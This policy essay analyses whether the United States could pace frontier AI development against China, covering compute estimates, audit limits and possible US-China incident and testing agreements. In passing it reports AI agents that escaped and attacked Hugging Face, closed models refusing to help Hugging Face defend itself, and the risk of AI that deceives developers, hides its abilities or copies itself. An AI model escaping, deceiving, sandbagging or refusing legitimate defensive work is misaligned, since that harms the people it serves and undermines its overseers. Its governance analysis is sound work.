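Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay within days. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join them, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter.

President Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). The accord he signed two weeks later does not limit the speed of AI development.

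Some critics of the industry distrust the proposal for other reasons. Trent thinks pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself.

### What do ordinary safety rules cost?

Safety regulation would set the United States back much less than people usually suppose when they warn that it would let China win. In late 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal.

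METR and Apollo Research, which both test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He assumed the same work would cost a large company $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% for everything. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next.

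If American companies could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best, the 2% increase in cost from the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the United States would lose only three to six days of its lead. Even if the cost were ten times the estimate, the loss would be only one to two months.

His estimate doesn't cover a pause or rules for businesses that use AI. Colorado's AI law of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and employers to assess every year whether their AI discriminates. Alexander thinks such rules could matter more in the contest with China, because China is strongest at using AI. The estimate also predates the federal bills that would let a regulator block a model. If a regulator blocked a finished model for three months, the company would lose that time even if the tests cost little.

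### Forethought's calculation

The research organisation Forethought published *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) in October. Parrack assumes that pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development, would make AI safer, and asks only whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. Under pacing, companies might cap the compute they use for research while continuing to serve customers.

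Parrack concludes that the United States appears able to slow down without losing its lead, because it is only months ahead in research but years ahead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument about compute a year and a half earlier.

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, by Parrack's estimate. A leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, which implies that the Chinese lab has a larger share of its country's total. Parrack estimates that the extra compute makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

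These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

speed advantage = (compute advantage)^0.51, so 3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9

To match the Chinese lab's speed, the American lab would need as much compute as the Chinese lab uses, which is 29% (1/3.5) of its own. It could use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab does. That would take 57% of the American lab's compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, so its lead would still grow.

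The American lab could slow down by almost half before its lead began to shrink. But slowing down is harder because speed scales with the square root of research compute. A lab that cut its research compute in half would lose only about 30% of its speed. To halve its speed, it would have to cut that compute by about three-quarters.

The calculation assumes that both labs have equally good researchers and methods, and that each uses the same share of its compute for research. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. A shortage of compute pushes labs to be efficient and to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. But Epoch AI adds that labs with plenty of compute also have efficiency advantages, and that a technique that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged.

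The calculation also doesn't fit the past few years well. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the lead should grow by almost 11 months a year. Chinese models have instead trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The speed advantage may be new, since AI has only recently become much help with AI research. Or Chinese developers may have kept up by learning from American models, in which case an American slowdown would give them less to learn from.

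Parrack gives two other reasons why pacing might not set the United States back much. One is that going too fast also causes delays. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. This shows that accidents slow a company down, but it doesn't show that a slower company would have avoided them, or that the time saved would make up for a year of pacing.

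The other reason to slow down is security. A lead is worth little if China can quickly steal the technology behind it, and American labs are not on course to keep out a determined government. Slowing down would give them time to improve their defences.

### Three objections

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The table applies Parrack's exponent to the first two. Only the top row is Parrack's own estimate.

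| Case | US lab's compute, as a multiple of its Chinese rival's | US research speed at full effort, as a multiple of the rival's | Share of its compute the US lab needs to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 29% |
| US has seven times China's compute, not nine | 2.7 | 1.67 | 37% |
| Smuggling doubles the Chinese lab's compute | 1.75 | 1.33 | 57% |
| China pools all its compute against one of five equal US labs | 1.8 | 1.35 | 56% |
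| China pools its compute and doubles it | 0.9 | 0.95 | Can't match |
| Chip sales cut the US advantage from nine times to two | 0.8 | 0.88 | Can't match |

In the pooling case, China gives one project every chip it has, including those that now serve customers. That would be very disruptive, but even a partial version would leave the United States much less room to slow down without losing its lead. American companies could respond by pooling their own compute, though antitrust law and their rivalry would make that harder.

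Chip smuggling is a realistic threat to the American lead in compute. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by IFP that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Legal sales could do even more damage, since IFP calculated that one proposal to allow them would have cut the ratio to about two. These ratios are for newly added compute, so total compute would shift more slowly. Still, an American government that wanted room to slow down would have a strong reason to enforce its export controls.

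Model theft would affect the American lead more than the speed of development would. If Chinese spies copied the best American model and wiped out a six-month lead, the American lab would need about seven months to rebuild it at full speed, or about 14 months if it used only twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab. Both figures assume no further thefts.

The objection about losing the lead by accident is the hardest to answer with arithmetic, because American officials can't see the models that Chinese companies use internally. They could therefore discover too late that China had pulled ahead. Parrack notes that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as workers, soldiers' assistants or cyber defenders. If China put half its compute into research, and the United States merely matched that amount, America would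 have about 17 times as much left for everything else. (If five American companies each matched it, the figure would be 13.)

Numbers help less if the Chinese models are better, because many copies of a model can't necessarily do what one better model can.

### Would a slower America mean a slower China?

The United States could slow down to some extent without losing its lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The AI Futures Project, which published the proposals, wants an international agreement but thinks starting with American rules may be good.

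The more China's progress depends on American technology, the more China would slow down if American companies did. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and American companies then slow to half speed. If all of China's progress is homegrown, it catches up in a year. If half of it comes from American chips, models and know-how, and that half also slows to half speed, China takes two years to catch up, which leaves an extra year for safety research.

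China wouldn't slow down immediately, because its developers could keep distilling models that American companies had already released. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, since it may explain a lot of China's progress and is comparatively easy to restrict. Restrictions show some signs of working. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

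People who oppose pacing think the risk of losing the lead isn't worth taking. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Trump sees tighter rules as a threat to America's lead over China, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies call the industry's warnings overblown or self-serving. A lost lead could be very hard to regain. If AI is starting to improve itself, the country that gets ahead may pull away faster every month, and a slowdown that looked safe at first could be disastrous within months. Nobody knows how much of China's progress is homegrown, and the United States would find out only by slowing down.

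The United States could also lose some of its researchers if it slowed down. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that Chinese engineers come to America partly for the salaries and partly because they can use much more compute there. A cap on research compute would make American labs less attractive, though they would still have more compute than labs in most other places. This would matter more if the slowdown lasted for years.

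Opponents of a slowdown are right that it could shrink the American lead, and Parrack's figures don't rule that out. But their argument is much weaker if the slowdown is moderate and American research stays at least as fast as China's than if American research falls to a small fraction of its present speed.

### What would count as slowing down?

Before a government can set a pace, it has to decide what to measure. Lifland and colleagues offer four options:

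- Companies stop improving their models for a time and use all their compute to serve customers.
- Companies spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Companies keep the danger from their models below a limit, such as a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

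A limit on risk is closest to what people want from pacing, and Lifland and colleagues consider it the best option in principle. It would let a company move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. But risk is harder to measure than compute, and estimates of it are very subjective, which would give an incompetent or malicious government a lot of room to misuse the rule.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) develop the compute option in more detail. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, so they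 want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

Parrack's exponent allows a rough estimate of how such caps would affect the lead. If a Chinese lab used 64% of its compute for capability research, an American lab with 3.5 times as much compute could match it by using 18%. Under a 15% cap, American research would be about 10% slower than Chinese research, and the lead would shrink by little more than a month a year. The second option from Lifland and colleagues allows at most 5% for capability research, and American research would run at about half the Chinese speed. Which of these caps the United States chose would probably affect the lead more than whether it slowed down at all.

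### Who would check, and who could refuse?

A cap is only useful if companies can't hide work from it. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define, since a safety experiment can also make a model more useful. They would count any work with that side effect as capability research, which would stop companies from relabelling their work but would also limit some valuable safety research. In a supplement, they concede that basic audits wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain by cheating. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

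Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, since they would be inside the company and could ask what a large job was for. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise but cannot impose a fine or stop a training run.

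Antitrust law is another obstacle. If competing companies agreed to develop products more slowly, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if they did it for safety. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may discuss how fast to build could also end up discussing prices or how to keep out smaller competitors. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to negotiate one.

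A government requirement would also cover a company that refuses to slow down. Under a voluntary agreement, Meta or any other developer could continue at full speed, hire researchers who were tired of waiting and take the others' customers. The others would then have to decide whether to keep their promise, and most of their safety frameworks already include exceptions for when a competitor is less careful. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order companies to pace their development today with little preparation. The president currently opposes this, and none of the bills that would allow such limits has passed.

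## What could the United States and China agree on?

The US and Chinese governments have already agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and they could probably agree to compare how they test models. People who want a slowdown usually hope that China will join, because the United States would risk at least part of its lead by slowing down alone. A joint slowdown is much less likely than these smaller agreements, because neither country could yet check whether the other was complying, and they disagree about whether a deal should leave China behind the United States.

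### The talks so far

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give AI that control, and it included no way to check compliance.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system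 for AI safety*. Bessent did not explain how this would work.

Trump then hosted Xi in Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

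It isn't clear whether the next round, planned for November, took place. Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a round of AI talks. Five days later, a caption beside an article by Abiri in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the talks as due that month.

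By the American account, the Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. That promise might allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Xinhua reported only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

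### What each side says it wants

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these statements with Bessent's offer of a formal channel. The two can be reconciled, because a channel for warnings doesn't limit what any American company can build. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

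Chinese leaders sound more willing to accept international rules. Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to play a central role and was ready to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. But China has rejected American calls to slow down, including Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing. Roytburg also reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington.

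The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day before the leaders met. Amodei proposed starting with a small agreement that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises and, later, a global alert system. Sam Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

Other speakers worried about who would control the rules. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation body, WAICO, warned against safety measures that became "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the council that closed American models had refused to help his company defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents, so it had used an open Chinese model. His example raises a real difficulty for any agreement that restricts open models, though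 Hugging Face has a commercial interest in them.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what the two countries tell their own citizens and companies. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of rule discussed.

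They called overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the material pointed to different views.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in new conditions or that people can't explain | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
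| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The topics with strong overlap would be easy to discuss, but they have little to do with catastrophe, and both governments would want reliable AI even without a treaty. Dangerous capabilities matter much more, but the two sides sometimes used similar words for different things when addressing them. Biden's 2023 order called for assessing how much AI would add to a person's ability to make a weapon, compared with what was already on the internet. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. Officials could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run tests that measure different things.

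The study is also out of date. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump has cancelled the most important of those documents, Biden's order. In the Chinese documents, Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control. China's 2026 safety framework discusses such behaviour at length, so the two countries' concerns about loss of control probably overlap more now. Sorting topics into three grades also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers graded each topic separately, then settled their differences by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members classified passages.

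### Warning each other about incidents

The incident channel is the easiest measure to agree on because neither country has to slow down or trust the other much to use it. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning might stop them from retaliating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the two countries' first mechanism for managing an AI crisis.

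The governments can set up the alert channel now, but they still have to decide when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do if a country failed to report one. It also proposed a shared scale of risk, since an alert about a "serious" incident means little if the two sides define the word differently.

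Verification is difficult even here. A country that receives a warning would want to know that the incident was an accident, because a government could launch a cyberattack and blame a rogue agent. The company's records could help settle this, but they might also reveal how its models work. It would be harder to check whether incidents had gone unreported. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but people outside a company might not notice an AI system that deceived its developers and never left their network.

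China and the United States also have a poor record of answering each other's calls. Lim and Kok note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would be most useful during this kind of crisis. Regular test calls and a duty officer with authority to reply would probably help more than a grander agreement.

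### Comparing how they test models

Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri goes further in an article for Caixin, arguing that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system.

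An exchange of testing methods needs hardly any verification, because a country that shared its less sensitive tests would lose little if the other kept its best ones secret. Both countries also have something to offer. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese standard that asks companies to test machine-learning systems against attackers with different amounts of knowledge, from people who see only a model's answers to people who control its inner workings. American and British institutes have more published experience of testing frontier models for hacking.

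The two countries could start by testing a model whose weights are public, such as Kimi K3. American and Chinese testers could each run the same tests and try to explain any difference in their results. Neither side would need access to the other's secrets. Some biological tests would have to stay private, since the questions and answers could help someone make a weapon.

A promise to test every model before release would be harder to check. Americans can download many Chinese models, but only after release, and Chinese officials can't download GPT or Claude at all. Each country would need to see dated test records from the other's companies, or both would need to trust the same outside evaluator.

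### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Both countries already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons however people make them. A new promise not to use AI to develop them would be politically easy but would add little, and like the convention, it would have no inspection system. Even inspectors might miss cheating by a government, because a small laboratory can use much of the same equipment for harmless and harmful work.

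An agreement about models would be more useful. The two governments could require developers to test whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, and to block that help if it does. They could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders. Testers in either country could verify some of this by trying to get dangerous answers from the other country's public models.

Open weights are the main obstacle to an agreement, because a serious one would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that crossed a danger threshold. That would affect Chinese companies more than American ones. China might reasonably want something in return, or at least a threshold that applied equally to American companies' closed models and took into account the known ways to bypass their safeguards.

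Both governments have good reasons to want an agreement to keep AI from helping terrorists engineer a disease, because the disease could spread to either country. Neither would give up much economic or military advantage, so this is probably the most valuable agreement they could reach without settling who is ahead in AI.

### Limits on automated AI research

A limit on AI systems that build their successors would address loss of control more directly. The two countries might require people to approve important research decisions, or restrict how much research AI agents can do without supervision. International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that bring together scientists from both countries, has already proposed related red lines. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, these red lines include AI that copies itself without permission and AI that deceives regulators.

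Outsiders can't verify such a limit today. The research happens on a company's own computers, and an agent running experiments may look much like an agent doing ordinary programming. Inspectors would need records of what the agents did, how much compute they used and which decisions people made. A company could also have staff approve an agent's proposals without reading them, which would satisfy a rule requiring human approval but defeat its purpose.

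Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it presumably wouldn't give Chinese inspectors the same access, and DeepSeek wouldn't welcome American ones. Each country could use its own evaluators and exchange summaries, although a government that wanted to cheat could tell its evaluators what to write. Evaluators from a third country might be more credible, but they would still have to persuade both sides that they wouldn't leak commercial secrets.

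The US government would first need the legal authority to keep its side of an agreement, which Congress could provide by passing the SAFE AI Act. China's position is also uncertain. Its 2026 safety framework warns about recursive self-improvement, but the Chinese company Z.ai wants its next model to train itself.

### A joint slowdown

A joint slowdown would require the most checking. Governments could probably find most very large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling and are hard to hide from satellites. But they still wouldn't know what companies were using the chips for, because a company can switch the same data centre from answering customers' questions to training a new model within a day.

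Small measurement errors would also matter far more on the American side. Suppose China has 100 units of compute, the United States has 700, and both countries let companies spend 15% of their compute on making AI more capable. China could then use 15 units for this and the United States 105. If audits left an error of six percentage points, as Larsen and Dean's estimate may imply, China could hide six units and the United States 42, nearly three times China's whole allowance. Under this kind of cap, Chinese officials would have more to fear from undetected cheating than Americans, who often worry that China would cheat.

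The example also shows why China might reject an agreement that sounds equal. If both countries could use the same percentage of their compute for capability research, American companies would have seven times as much for it. If each country were limited to 15 units instead, China would have a better chance to catch up, but the United States could use only about 2% of its compute for capability research. Another option is to limit how capable or dangerous a model can be, whichever country builds it. That wouldn't keep China in second place, but governments would need much better tests than they have now.

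### Could trade pressure produce a deal?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using trade pressure to reach a pacing deal that does not fix China in second place. Pressure might persuade China to accept burdens that the United States also accepts, but a Chinese leader would find it very hard to sign away any chance of catching up.

China's commerce ministry said the United States and China had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials can therefore trade a concession on tariffs or chips for one on AI safety, but a dispute over tariffs can also interrupt the safety talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal were straining relations immediately after the Shenzhen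 meeting.

It is also unclear how much pressure the United States can apply. The tariff cuts under discussion cover about $30 billion of imports in each direction, a small sum compared with what either country expects to gain from AI. Access to better chips would be a more tempting offer, but Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before.

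Selling China chips in exchange for a slowdown would give it more to gain from cheating, because it would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. The United States could reduce this danger by instead offering access to chips in data centres outside China. It could cut off that access later, though this would also make China wary of the offer. Tariff relief would create less risk for both sides, since a country can restore tariffs much more easily than it can take back chips.

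### Who would carry out an agreement?

The two governments don't have matching institutions. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials who can bargain about chips and tariffs, but they presumably need others to explain how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, so the type of official in charge has also changed.

CAISI has no exact Chinese equivalent, because CnAISDA talks to foreign institutes while CAICT and other members do the testing. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so a Chinese tester who shared information with CAISI would be sharing it with the department that controls chip exports to China.

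American officials also have fewer ways to find out what their own companies are doing. The White House has told companies to report models that go rogue, but the federal government can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows about. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out to Lim and Kok that companies had no role in the proposed alert system, which he expected to do little to reduce competition.

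Some cooperation could begin below the national level. According to 玉渊谭天's post, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could build trust and try out arrangements first. California already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, so it has useful experience to share. But it can't make a treaty with China or control export rules.

### Cheating and containment

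American sceptics argue that a country that is behind gains whenever the leader slows down. China could sign an agreement, argue for months about inspections and use the time to catch up. The sceptics can point to unanswered calls and the dispute over distillation. Cheating might also be harder to discover in China, where employees and journalists have less freedom to expose it.

This is a good reason not to begin a joint slowdown before inspections work, but a much weaker reason to reject the smaller agreements. China gains no lead from a warning about an escaped agent, and the United States can compare test results without delaying a model. The distillation dispute is also only indirect evidence about whether China would keep a treaty, because it concerns companies breaking terms of use, not the Chinese government breaking an agreement on AI.

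Chinese critics argue that Washington's real aim is to contain China. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington, and even American supporters of pacing such as Anthropic, want China to slow down and stay behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China saw this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem.

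Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected more American restrictions and thought these would push companies towards self-sufficiency. Some also believed Washington wanted talks because China was gaining the upper hand. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that put American models about half a year ahead, and the summer's accidents had given American officials another reason to talk. The suspicion that the United States wants to contain China has much better support, because American officials and companies openly say they want to preserve the lead.

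Chinese officials also have to consider whether an American promise would last. A later president could abandon an informal agreement as quickly as Trump cancelled Biden's AI order. A treaty would be more durable but would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make a modest start there by naming the officials who will answer the incident channel.
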